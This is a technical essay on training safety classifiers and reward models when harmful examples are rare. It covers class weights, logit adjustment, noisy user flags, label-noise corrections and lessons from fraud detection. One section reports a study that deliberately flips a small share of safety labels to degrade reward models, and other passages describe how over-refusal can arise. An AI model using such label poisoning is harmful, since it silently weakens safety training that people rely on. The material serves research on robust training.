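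King and Zeng give a rough formula for the error in the constant term in a special case with one input. When events are rare, it reduces to −1/(2*k*), where *k* is the number of events. The estimated odds of harm would be about 0.5% too low with 100 harmful examples and about 5% too low with 10, whether the dataset has 100,000 rows or 10 million. The error can be larger in more complicated models. In simulations with 20,000 cases, 0.15% of them events, King and Zeng's corrections still changed the estimated risk of the most affected cases by 1.8 percentage points. They expected larger effects in models with many parameters, such as neural networks.

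Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved that as a dataset grows and events become rarer, the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of events, not the size of the dataset. A researcher can therefore discard most of the common cases with little or no loss of precision, as long as those that remain still far outnumber the events. Copying the events, however, can make the estimates worse.

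The difference between two averages shows why. Assuming that both groups are equally spread out, its variance is proportional to

1/100 + 1/99,900

Discarding 99% of the harmless examples raises this by about 10%, while finding another 100 harmful examples halves it. King and Zeng give a similar rule of thumb that when common cases are costly to collect, it is seldom worth collecting more than two to five times as many of them as rare ones.

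That rule is riskier for a safety classifier. It assumes that the model has roughly the right form and that harmless cases are much alike. A few hundred harmless responses might include hardly any good answers about medicines, which the classifier could mistake for dangerous ones. Discarding harmless examples at random saves effort, but it also discards most of the unusual harmless cases.

### Reweighting, resampling and logit adjustment

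Developers commonly respond to class imbalance with reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each harmful example by a fixed number called the class weight. With a class weight of 999, the 100 harmful examples supply half of the initial gradient. The best constant prediction rises from 0.1% to 50%, so the model no longer has to lower every score early in training.

Resampling changes the dataset instead. Suppose the developer wants harmful examples to make up 10% of it. They could use each of the 100 harmful examples 111 times, which gives 11,100 alongside the 99,900 harmless ones. They could also keep the 100 harmful examples and a random 900 harmless ones, but this throws away 99% of the harmless examples. Neither method adds any new harmful responses to the dataset.

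*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) revived an older method of adjusting scores according to how common each class is. The developer can train normally and then subtract the logarithm of each class's frequency from that class's logit. With two classes and a base rate of 0.1%, this adds ln(999), or about 6.9, to the logit for harm. The threshold for a flag drops from a 50% probability of harm to 0.1%, so the classifier flags every response that is more likely than average to be harmful.

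Alternatively, the developer can build the offset into the loss, so that a logit of zero stands for a probability of 0.1%. A harmful example then produces a gradient 999 times as large as a harmless one does from the first step. *Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) describes the same effect for images, where if two examples have equal logits, the one from the rarer class gets the larger gradient.

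Logit adjustment aims to minimize the balanced error, which is the average of the classes' error rates. The detector that catches 90% of harms and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a balanced error of 5.5%, while a detector that never flags anything has one of 50%, so balanced error is a better guide than accuracy. But at a base rate of 0.1%, minimizing it treats one missed harm as being as bad as 999 false flags. A developer who thinks a missed harm is only 50 times as bad as a false flag should use a smaller offset.

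The methods differ quite a lot in accuracy on image benchmarks. Luo, Hong and colleagues compared several of them in *Revive Re-weighting in Imbalanced Learning by Density Ratio Estimation*, using a set of 100 classes in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The table shows accuracy on test data in which all classes count equally.

| Training method | Accuracy |
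|---|---:|
| Plain cross-entropy | 42.7% |
| Focal loss, which reduces the loss on easy examples | 43.0% |
| Fixed class weights, adjusted for overlap between examples | 43.5% |
| Logit adjustment | 48.2% |
| Weights updated during training | 48.5% |
| Updated weights with logit adjustment | 49.4% |

Luo and colleagues propose updating the weights during training. Their method estimates how far the features of each class differ from those in a balanced dataset and changes the weights accordingly. On a larger set of 1,000 classes, it scored 45.2%, compared with 47.9% for logit adjustment.

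Combining two corrections for class imbalance can also overcorrect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports that adding balanced resampling to logit adjustment lowered overall accuracy from 47.2% to 45.0% and accuracy on the common classes from 62.4% to 48.7%. In a safety classifier, where nearly all traffic is harmless, a similar drop would cause many false flags.

Logit adjustment also relies on rare examples looking the same in training and in use, as *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out, but a class with few examples may not cover the variety that turns up later. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) models the data as two overlapping clusters and finds that rebalancing is unnecessary when the signal separating them is strong. When the signal is moderate, rebalancing is crucial, because without it the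 classifier gets almost every rare example wrong. When the signal is weak, no amount of rebalancing beats random guessing.

### When class weights lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they made no clear difference. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, about the same as the 78% agreement between models with equal weights but different random starting points.

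The reason lies in what happens after a network separates its training data, meaning that it classifies every training example correctly. Cross-entropy can still fall, because the network can make its correct predictions more confident. Let the margin *m* be the distance of an example's logit on the correct side of zero. For large margins the loss is close to e^(−*m*), and a class weight *w* changes it to

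*w* × e^(−*m*) = e^(−(*m* − ln *w*))

A weight of 999 is equivalent to subtracting 6.9 from the margin, which matters a lot when margins are around 5 and very little when they are in the hundreds. Margins keep growing as training continues, so the weight matters less and less.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that the effect of weighting examples in a linear classifier depends on whether a boundary can separate the classes. If one can, training converges to the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and the weights affect only how quickly it gets there. If the classes overlap, the weights permanently affect the position of the boundary, because the model has to get some examples wrong and the weights determine which mistakes add more to the loss.

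Developers can preserve the effect of class weights in several ways. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of it, apparently by stopping the margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Developers cannot determine from either result how strong a penalty to use for a given class weight. In a smaller replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) also saw the effect fade, after about 230 epochs. L2 regularization restored some of it when the training data were balanced, but did not help when they were imbalanced.

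Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replaced the loss's exponential tail with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/*m*, where *m* is the margin. With a weight of 10, the loss becomes 10/*m*, so a weighted example needs ten times the margin of an unweighted one to reach the same loss, however large the margins become.

They tested the new loss on cats and dogs at a ratio of 10 to 1 and on photographs of faces, training past the point where the networks fitted every training example. The new loss raised test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. In their theoretical setting, the best weight was roughly the cube of the imbalance ratio, or about 1,000 for a ratio of 10 to 1. The gains over other methods were less clear. Discarding examples from the common class was a strong baseline, and a carefully tuned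 competing method did 2% better on the cats and dogs. Stopping training early also made the weights more effective with either loss.

Early stopping is close to normal practice when fine-tuning a language model. Byrd and Lipton repeated their experiment with BERT, an early language model, which they trained to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Class weights would therefore still make a difference in a short fine-tuning run, but the size of that difference depends on when the developer stops, which is awkward for a safety setting.

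Changing the dataset shifted the network's predictions more reliably than changing the loss. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images of one animal, the predictions shifted towards the other, and weighting the classes to compensate did not shift them back. Removing examples changes which points the decision boundary has to separate, which class weights cannot do.

### Reading the scores after enrichment

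Enrichment changes the meaning of a classifier's scores. The starting odds of harm are 1 to 999 in live traffic at a base rate of 0.1%, but 1 to 9 in a dataset that is 10% harmful. The content of a response, like a flag, multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratio in both settings. To convert odds learned on the enriched dataset into odds for live traffic, the developer divides out the dataset's starting odds and multiplies by those of live traffic:

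live odds = model's odds × (1/999) ÷ (1/9) = model's odds ÷ 111

A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1. Dividing by 111 gives odds of 1 to 111, or a probability of 1/112, which is about 0.9%.

| Score from a model trained on 10% harmful data | Probability of harm at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

King and Zeng recommend this correction for logistic regression. They subtract a constant from the logit, which in this example is ln(111), or about 4.7. The same correction applies whether the developer copied the harmful examples, discarded harmless ones or used a class weight of 111, provided the model's scores were calibrated for the data it trained on. Networks often give overconfident scores, so Menon and colleagues suggest calibrating the scores first or tuning the constant.

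The correction doesn't change how responses rank, so if reviewers read the 500 highest-scoring responses each day, they see the same 500 with or without it. A threshold that the developer chose by measuring recall and false flags on live traffic also needs no correction, because those measurements already reflect the base rate.

Correcting the score matters when something else treats it as a probability. Suppose the reward for a response is its usefulness minus 10 times its probability of harm. A response with an uncorrected score of 0.5 loses 5 points, but with the corrected probability of 0.009 it loses only 0.09. Training an assistant on the uncorrected reward would strongly discourage responses that are harmless more than 99% of the time, which is one way over-refusal can arise.

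The correction can also change the order of responses when different harms were enriched by different amounts. If two harms each have a base rate of 0.1%, and the developer raises one to 10% of its training set and the other to 50%, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 0.9% probability of the first harm and a 0.1% probability of the second. Ranking responses by their raw scores would send reviewers too many of the second kind.

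A constant offset works only if the harmful examples in the dataset are a fair sample of the harmful responses in live traffic. King and Zeng give the example of a study that compares liver cancer patients from a hospital with a random sample of the whole population. Besides having cancer, the patients differ from everyone else in having sought medical care and the right tests. Safety datasets can have the same flaw. If the harmful examples come from people trying to provoke the model and the harmless ones come from ordinary users, the classifier may learn to recognize the style of the provocation, which no adjustment to the constant term would correct.

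An assistant trained on an enriched dataset is harder to correct than a classifier. Its tendency to refuse or comply is spread across many parameters and many possible wordings, so a developer can't correct it by subtracting 4.7 from a single logit. A developer who changes the mix of training conversations, as Meta did for its chat characters, has to check the resulting behaviour on realistic traffic.

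### When raters compare two responses

Because a reward model learns from differences between scores, only pairs that differ in harm teach it about harm directly. Suppose each response has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful. The chance that exactly one of a pair is harmful is 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.2%, so 100,000 pairs would include about 200 useful ones. In practice, the chances are not independent because both responses answer the same prompt. If the assistant makes a certain mistake every time someone asks a certain question, both responses contain the mistake and the pair is useless for correcting it. If 0.1% of prompts always produced harm and the rest never did, the base rate would still be 0.1%, but there would be no useful pairs. Comparisons between an assistant's own responses are therefore least able to correct its consistent mistakes. A developer can fix this by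 writing a safe response to pair with the harmful one.

Training on comparisons also lacks the early stage that helps a classifier learn from rare examples. A classifier first learns the base rate, and after that ordinary harmless examples hardly affect its updates. A comparison has no base rate to learn, because adding the same amount to both scores does not change the predicted preference. Each pair's effect on the update is scaled by the probability that the reward model gave to the response the rater rejected.

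Many ordinary comparisons are matters of taste, and they exert a pull on the reward model even when it is perfectly calibrated. If raters split 70 to 30 between two styles, the pull is 0.3 on most of those pairs and 0.7 on the others, an average of 0.42. These pulls cancel over a large dataset but not within a small batch. With 200 useful pairs among 100,000, and a pull of 0.5 from each pair whose harm the model has not yet learned to notice, the useful pairs supply about 0.24% of the total. The complaint that rare examples get drowned out is therefore more accurate for reward models than for classifiers. The complaint also assumes that raters notice the harm and prefer the safer response, which they may not.

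### When the model has to produce the harm first

A labelled dataset keeps its harmful examples, and every epoch returns to them. In reinforcement learning, a reward can only penalize harm that the model actually produces. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance that a batch of 128 responses contains at least one harmful one is

1 − 0.999^128 ≈ 12%

About seven in eight batches therefore contain no harmful response for training to penalize directly. At GPT-5.4's measured rate of 3.7 unsafe self-harm responses per 100,000, about one batch in 210 would contain such a response. The reward signal would also have to score it as harmful for training to penalize it.

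A simple model shows how this differs from supervised learning. Suppose the assistant gives a harmful response with probability *q*, and harm reduces the reward by 1. The average gradient on the logit for the harmful response is −*q* × (1 − *q*). Its size is 0.09 at *q* = 10% and about 0.001 at *q* = 0.1%, roughly 90 times smaller. In a classifier, a harmful example produces a larger gradient when the model did not expect it, but here the average gradient against a harmful response shrinks as the response becomes rarer. Training therefore removes common failures quickly and leaves many rare ones. Methods that rescale rewards would change these numbers, but they cannot penalize a response that never appears.

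Harmful responses that never appear in training can still become less likely, because the same parameters produce many different responses. A penalty for recommending aspirin to someone on a blood thinner may also discourage the assistant from approving ibuprofen for that person. Shared parameters can also make unseen harmful responses more likely. If a reward for agreeable answers makes the assistant more likely to say yes, it may also become more likely to approve the ibuprofen, and the reward will not correct this until a sampled response contains the mistake. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model offers some protection against new failures, but it also tends to preserve the starting model's rare failures.

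Developers can raise the odds that a batch includes a failure by training on prompts that are more likely to draw out harm. GPT-5.4 failed 1.3% of OpenAI's hard prompts on self-harm, and at that rate 81% of batches of 128 would include at least one failure. This helps only with failures that the chosen prompts can produce. GPT-5.4 passed all the hard prompts about extremism despite its failures in live use, so there might have been nothing to penalize in reinforcement learning on those prompts.

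## What wrong and missing flags do to training

False flags and missed harms damage training in different ways, even when they are equally likely. Suppose a rater mislabels 1% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 responses are harmful, the rater misses one of them and wrongly flags 999 harmless responses. The false flags outnumber the 99 correct ones by about ten to one, while only one of the 98,902 unflagged responses is harmful. Even if the rater missed half the harmful responses, 99.95% of the unflagged responses would be harmless.

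Missed harms hurt training mainly by reducing the number of correct flags, which is already small. If raters always miss the same kind of harm, the dataset has no flagged example of it.

### What a model learns from flags that are mostly wrong

Only 90 of the opening detector's 1,089 flags, about 8%, were correct. A model penalised on those flags learns to avoid whatever distinguishes the flagged responses from the rest, so what it learns depends mainly on which harmless responses the detector flags.

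If the 999 wrong flags fall on harmless responses at random, only the 90 harms distinguish the flagged group from the unflagged one. The average difference between the groups is then about 8% of the true difference between harmful and harmless responses. Random errors shrink the difference without changing its direction. However, if the groups are equally spread out, the 1,089 flags measure the true difference only about as precisely as 0.0826² × 1,089 ≈ 7 correctly labelled harms would.

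Systematic errors in the flags change the direction of training. Suppose 5% of responses are about medicines, including 10 of the 100 harmful ones, and all the false flags are on harmless answers about medicines.

| | Responses | Truly harmful | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| About medicines | 5,005 | 10 (0.20%) | 1,008 (20%) |
| Everything else | 94,995 | 90 (0.095%) | 81 (0.085%) |

Answers about medicines are about twice as likely to be harmful as other answers, but the detector flags them about 240 times as often. Training an assistant on these flags would make it refuse too many questions about medicines, and more data of the same kind would only make this worse. A model could in principle learn to tell dangerous answers about medicines from harmless ones, because the detector flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones. But the model would have only nine correct flags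 to learn from.

Random label errors tend to do limited damage in experiments. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 0.804 on RewardBench, where guessing scores 0.5. The score was still 0.722 with 75% random labels and fell close to chance only when every label was random. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) randomly flipped the labels on 10–30% of about 20,000 comparisons. A small model trained on this data with the paper's method, which allows for reversed labels, won 53–55% of contests against one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. Both experiments measured average quality on ordinary comparisons, where thousands of correct labels remain to offset the wrong ones.

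Having several raters label each response helps only if their errors are independent. If five raters each miss a harm 20% of the time, the majority misses it about 6% of the time. If the harm is subtle and each rater misses it 60% of the time, the majority misses it 68% of the time, and adding raters increases that rate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, and that averaging would not remove the shift, so it would enter the reward model. They propose this as a hypothesis and have not measured the effect.

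### Correcting the loss for known error rates

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed errors that depend only on an example's true class. Let *m* be the share of harms that go unflagged and *f* the false positive rate. The chance that a response gets a flag is then

P(flag) = (1 − *m* − *f*) × P(harm) + *f*

For the opening detector, the chance of a flag is 0.89 × P(harm) + 0.01. This chance rises with the risk of harm, so a classifier that learned it perfectly would still rank responses correctly. When harm is rare, though, the constant 0.01 makes up most of the chance. Doubling the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the chance of a flag only from 1.09% to 1.18%.

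Natarajan and colleagues' remedy is a corrected loss. Write *H* for the loss a response would add if its label were "harmful" and *S* for the loss if its label were "harmless". The developer replaces the usual loss with

flagged response: [(1 − *f*) × *H* − *m* × *S*] / (1 − *m* − *f*)

unflagged response: [(1 − *m*) × *S* − *f* × *H*] / (1 − *m* − *f*)

They prove that the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on the true labels. In the example, each flagged response counts as 1.112 harmful examples, and each unflagged response subtracts 0.0112. The flagged responses add up to 1,211 harmful examples and the unflagged responses subtract 1,111, leaving the correct total of 100.

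The correction requires *m* + *f* to be less than 1, so recall must exceed the false positive rate. When the two rates are equal, flags carry no information and the formula divides by zero. Thumbs-down ratings in Anthropic's study of Claude fail this condition as flags for disempowering conversations, because their likelihood ratio was below 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same threshold in reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker. On programming tasks with artificial noise, errors mainly slowed learning as long as the checker accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones. When it accepted wrong answers more often, further training made the model worse.

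The developer also has to know the error rates. Natarajan and colleagues assume known rates in their proofs and tune them on held-out noisy data in their experiments. Moderately wrong rates did little damage on their six benchmark datasets, but positives made up 29–57% of those datasets. Errors in the rates matter far more when harmful examples are rare. If the developer of the opening detector believed that *f* was 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected total would be 212 harmful examples instead of 100, and if they believed it was 1.1%, the total would be negative.

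The correction also doesn't restore the information that noise destroys. On a heart dataset of 270 cases, a classifier trained with the corrected loss was 83% accurate when the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, but only 57% accurate when they flipped 40%.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives a version of the formula for DPO, which trains on comparisons between two responses. This version uses a single flip rate and breaks down when that rate reaches 50%. A single rate can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose raters choose the worse response in 10% of ordinary pairs but prefer the harmful response in 60% of the pairs that differ in harm. If 200 of 100,000 pairs differ in harm, the overall flip rate is 10.1%. A correction based on that figure would treat the raters' preference for harm as mostly right.

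Recent methods let the error rate vary from one example to another. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) builds such a rate into the losses for reward models and DPO. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, point out that noisy labels alone are generally not enough to estimate these rates, so their method also uses a small set of clean labels. They added simulated errors to a safety dataset, kept 5% of the labels clean, and measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained. The reward model explained 65% with ordinary training, 69% with a correction that used one global error rate, and 80% with their method. An assistant trained with their reward model scored 0.79 on a safety benchmark, compared with 0.67 for one trained with the ordinary reward model.

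However, the clean set has to include the harm in question. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random set of 5,000 clean labels would contain about five harmful responses, counting every kind of harm.

### When most harms carry no flag

User feedback poses a more extreme version of the problem, since most harms go unflagged. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, studied datasets in which every labelled example is a true positive and the unlabelled ones may be either positive or negative. In the noise model above, this means that *f* is zero and 1 − *m* is the recall, so

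P(flag) = recall × P(harm)

A developer can train an ordinary classifier to predict flags and then divide its scores by the recall. Elkan and Noto estimate the recall by averaging the classifier's scores on held-out flagged examples. Those examples are certainly harmful, so a perfect classifier would give each a score equal to the recall. In a simulation where 20% of positives had labels, an estimate from 20 labelled examples was 19.3%.

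They also propose counting each unlabelled example as partly positive and partly negative. If recall is 20% and a response had a 10% chance of being flagged, it had a 50% chance of being harmful. If it wasn't flagged, that chance falls to 44%, so training counts it as 0.44 of a harmful example and 0.56 of a harmless one.

Elkan and Noto tested the method on a search for one family of proteins in a general database. They had 2,453 labelled positives and 4,906 unlabelled records, including 348 positives they had identified by hand. The weighted method scored 0.942 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.947 for a classifier given all the true labels. But about 88% of the positives in that test had labels, a far larger share than in user feedback.

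The method also assumes that every harmful response has the same chance of being flagged. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, call this assumption "very strong" and propose that the chance may depend on some of an example's attributes. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that the labelled positives may be those that are easier to obtain or more obvious.

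User feedback breaks the assumption in this way because rudeness is easier to notice than a medical error. Suppose an assistant produces equal numbers of rude replies and dangerous medical errors, and users flag 20% of the rude replies and 0.1% of the errors. Nearly all the flagged examples are rude replies, so the estimated recall is about 20%. After the correction, an obviously rude reply correctly gets a probability of harm close to 100%. A medical error that is certainly harmful gets about 0.5%, and nothing in the flags shows that this estimate is wrong.

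Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by positive feedback in real chats were slightly more toxic than random ones, partly because users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Software that looks for feedback in users' messages also makes errors. When GPT-4o-mini labeled every user message in a conversation, 61% of the messages it identified as feedback were correct, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. Training directly on whether feedback was positive or negative gave mixed results. With data from one of the two chat collections, it raised one model's score on short questions from 3.1 to 5.1 and lowered another's score on harder questions from 26.0 to 24.3.

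Whether a model learns unflagged harms as good behaviour depends on the training method. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant to reproduce every unflagged response. If 0.1% of responses are harmful and users flag 20% of those, the other 80% stay in the training set, and the harmful share falls only to about 0.08%.

Reinforcement learning compares responses, so it can do better. If each flagged response gets a reward of −1 and each unflagged one gets +1, and users flag 1% of harmless responses, then a harmless response gets 0.98 on average. A rude one gets 0.6, so training discourages rudeness even though most rude responses go unflagged. The medical error gets 0.998, slightly more than the harmless response, so training favours it.

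### Flipped labels in a safety reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, measured how much a few wrong labels harm reward models. They trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons from two safety datasets, then retrained them after reversing 0.5% to 5% of the labels. In some runs they reversed labels at random, and in others they reversed the labels of comparisons that were especially informative about safety. The table shows scores on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

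| Labels reversed | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 0.5%, random | 93.2 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 90.2 |
| 5%, random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 0.5%, informative about safety | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| 1%, informative about safety | 79.7 | 89.1 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| 2.5%, informative about safety | 78.1 | 87.7 | 82.2 | 90.8 |
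| 5%, informative about safety | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

About 510 concentrated errors lowered the models' safety scores by eight or nine points, while 5,100 random errors lowered them by one point at most. The concentrated errors barely showed in the chat scores, so a developer who watched only general quality would have missed the drop in safety. Random errors lowered chat scores by about five points at the 5% level, although Shi and colleagues describe their effect as minimal.

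Because the researchers picked the labels deliberately, these results are closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary mistakes. Raters who consistently misjudge one kind of harm would also concentrate their errors, though each error would probably do less damage. But this dataset had many safety comparisons. If only 200 of 100,000 comparisons differ in harm, as in the earlier example, 0.5% of the labels (500) is more than enough to reverse all of them.

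In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues removed between 2% and 10% of the comparisons, choosing those that seemed to contribute least to safety or to work against it. Removing 4% raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing 10% gave smaller gains, to 93.4 and 95.8. They suggest that heavier removal discards "informative yet rare boundary cases". That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the paper reports two different safety scores for the larger model at 8% removal, 95.95 and 94.83. That 1.12-point gap is wider than the model's 0.7-point decline between 4% and 10% removal.

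### How cleaning can delete the rare cases

Developers usually look for wrong labels by checking them against a model's predictions. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that works this way, on five public feedback datasets. It marked 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as suspect, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. These figures are not error rates, because a model that cannot predict people's choices at all will disagree with about half of the labels, and a correct label on an unusual case also looks suspect.

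Models can identify wrong labels to some extent. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reversed 20% of the labels in a preference dataset and estimated during training how likely each label was to be wrong. The average estimate was 47% for reversed labels and 20% for the others. When a reversed label was compared with an unmodified one, the reversed label had the higher estimate 73% of the time. Some of the unmodified labels may also have been wrong, since a separate reward model's output did not match 23% of the labels in a held-out part of the dataset.

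Deleting suspect labels is risky when harm is rare. One common approach drops the examples with the highest loss. Early in training, a classifier has learned little more than how common flags are, so in the opening example every flagged response has a loss of about 4.5 and every unflagged one a loss of about 0.01. Deleting the 1% of examples with the highest loss would raise the share of correct labels from 99.0% to 99.9%, but it would also remove 1,000 of the 1,089 flags, including about 83 of the 90 correct ones.

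Waiting to correct flags until the model has learned more helps with common harms, which resemble one another. *PLC-DPO* makes only 1.9% of its total correction in the first fifth of training. But a correct flag on an unusual harm can still look like a mistake at the end of training. The ibuprofen reply reads much like hundreds of harmless answers about headaches, so a correct flag on it conflicts with the labels on nearly all similar replies.

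Pan and colleagues used this kind of comparison to filter out examples whose labels disagree with those of similar examples. The filter made the assistants they trained safer, but they tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF, where unsafe responses are common. They acknowledge that the filter depends on correct labels being more consistent with those of similar examples than wrong labels are.

A developer can avoid this risk by sending suspect flags to an expert instead of deleting them. An expert who reviewed all 1,089 flags would relabel the 999 false ones as harmless and keep the 90 harms. By the measure used earlier, the flags would then be worth 90 correctly labelled harms instead of seven. Finding the 10 missed harms would mean reading the other 98,911 responses.

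## What fraud detection found about training on rare cases

Card companies already send suspicious cases to experts and train their next model on the experts' labels. About one online payment in 500 is fraudulent, so fraud is nearly as rare as harm in the examples above. Researchers have used tens of millions of real payments to compare ways of training on these labels.

### How a payment gets its label

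*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system modelled on the one their industrial partner uses. Fixed rules block the most obvious frauds at the moment of payment. A classifier scores the payments that go through, and investigators phone the cardholders whose payments score highest to ask whether they made them. The larger of the paper's two datasets has 54.8 million payments made over 296 days, and 0.24% of those payments were fraudulent. That is about 185,000 payments and 440 frauds a day, but the researchers assumed that investigators could check only 100 cards a day.

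Cardholders supply the other labels when they find a strange charge on a statement and dispute it, which can take weeks. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, the company records it as genuine and adds it to the training data. A fraud that both the model and the cardholder miss therefore becomes an example of a genuine payment.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on different combinations of these labels. They assumed the delayed labels arrived after a week. The table gives average results for the larger dataset. The ROC area is the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one.

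| Training data | Precision among alerted payments | Precision among alerted cards | ROC area |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two models, one for each kind of label, averaged | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Checked alerts only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Every payment from the past week, correctly labelled | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |
| Checked alerts and delayed labels pooled | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |

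The third row is an ideal that no company could achieve, since it would require checking every payment. Comparing it with the last row suggests that the week's delay lowered precision by about six points. But the model trained only on checked alerts beat the ideal one by ten points, so recent data cannot fully explain its advantage. The checked alerts that turned out to be genuine are the payments most easily mistaken for fraud, and a model that picks the riskiest 100 cards has to distinguish those payments from fraud. A random sample of genuine payments contains few of them.

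Pooling the labels lost most of this advantage because the delayed labels far outnumbered the checked alerts. Training a separate model on each set of labels and averaging their scores gave the alerts half the influence. Averaging also helped when fraud changed suddenly, which the researchers simulated by joining non-consecutive months. Precision among cards fell by 7.7% for the averaged model and 12.5% for the model trained on delayed labels.

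### Why blind spots persist

Checked alerts are an example of selective labels, which are outcomes known only if an earlier decision revealed them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing the problem for machine learning in 2017. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes how the problem recurs when a company retrains its model. The current model scores each case, the company sees the outcome only if the score passes a threshold, and the next model learns from those outcomes.

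Suppose 100,000 payments arrive in each round, divided into ten categories, and investigators can check 1,000. Electronics has 2,000 payments, of which 5% are fraudulent. Subscriptions also has 2,000, of which 10% are fraudulent, but the charges are so small that cardholders never dispute them. The other eight categories have no fraud. The first model was trained before subscription fraud began, so it gives high scores only to electronics payments. One company checks the 1,000 payments with the highest scores. Another checks the top 800 and 20 random payments in each category.

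| Average result | All checks on the highest scores | 200 random checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Round 1: electronics frauds found | 50 | 41 |
| Round 1: subscription frauds found | 0 | 2 |
| Subscription fraud rate learned in retraining | 0% | 10% |
| Round 2: electronics frauds found | 50 | 1 |
| Round 2: subscription frauds found | 0 | 82 |
| Total found, out of 600 | 100 | 126 |

The first company also overestimates how much fraud it catches. Based on its checks, it estimates that there are 100 frauds in each round and that it catches half of them, but there are 300 and it catches 17%.

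With random checks, the second company catches seven fewer frauds in the first round, and it phones 160 cardholders per round in categories with no fraud. If subscription fraud did not exist, it would catch nine fewer every round. The checks can also miss subscription fraud, since 20 subscription payments will include no fraud about 12% of the time. Sampling by category makes a miss much less likely. If the company drew its 200 payments from the whole stream, only about four would be subscriptions, and the sample would miss subscription fraud two times in three.

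Reweighting the checked alerts takes less work than making random checks, but it worked badly for Dal Pozzolo and colleagues. They gave more weight to payments that investigators were less likely to check, so that the training data would better resemble ordinary traffic. Precision for the alerts-only model fell from 73% to 68% on the larger dataset and to 59% on the smaller one. The payments investigators are most likely to check are also the most likely to be fraudulent, so the weights reduced the influence of the most useful examples. The same correction worked when the researchers chose the labelled payments at random from those above €500.

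De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail on this kind of data. Reweighting cannot help with types of payment that investigators never check, because there are no outcomes to weight. They propose using experts' past decisions as labels where those decisions were consistent, but a model trained this way would also learn any mistakes the experts made consistently.

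### What random checks have achieved

Fraud investigators do not like checking payments at random. In an earlier paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) wrote that asking investigators to check many uninteresting payments would not be acceptable.

In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of random checks on 12 million payments over 60 days. When they replaced five of each day's 100 checks with random ones, precision fell significantly. This is unsurprising, because at a fraud rate of 0.2%, the 300 random checks would find only 0.6 frauds on average. The random checks replaced good alerts, and the model learned almost nothing about fraud from them.

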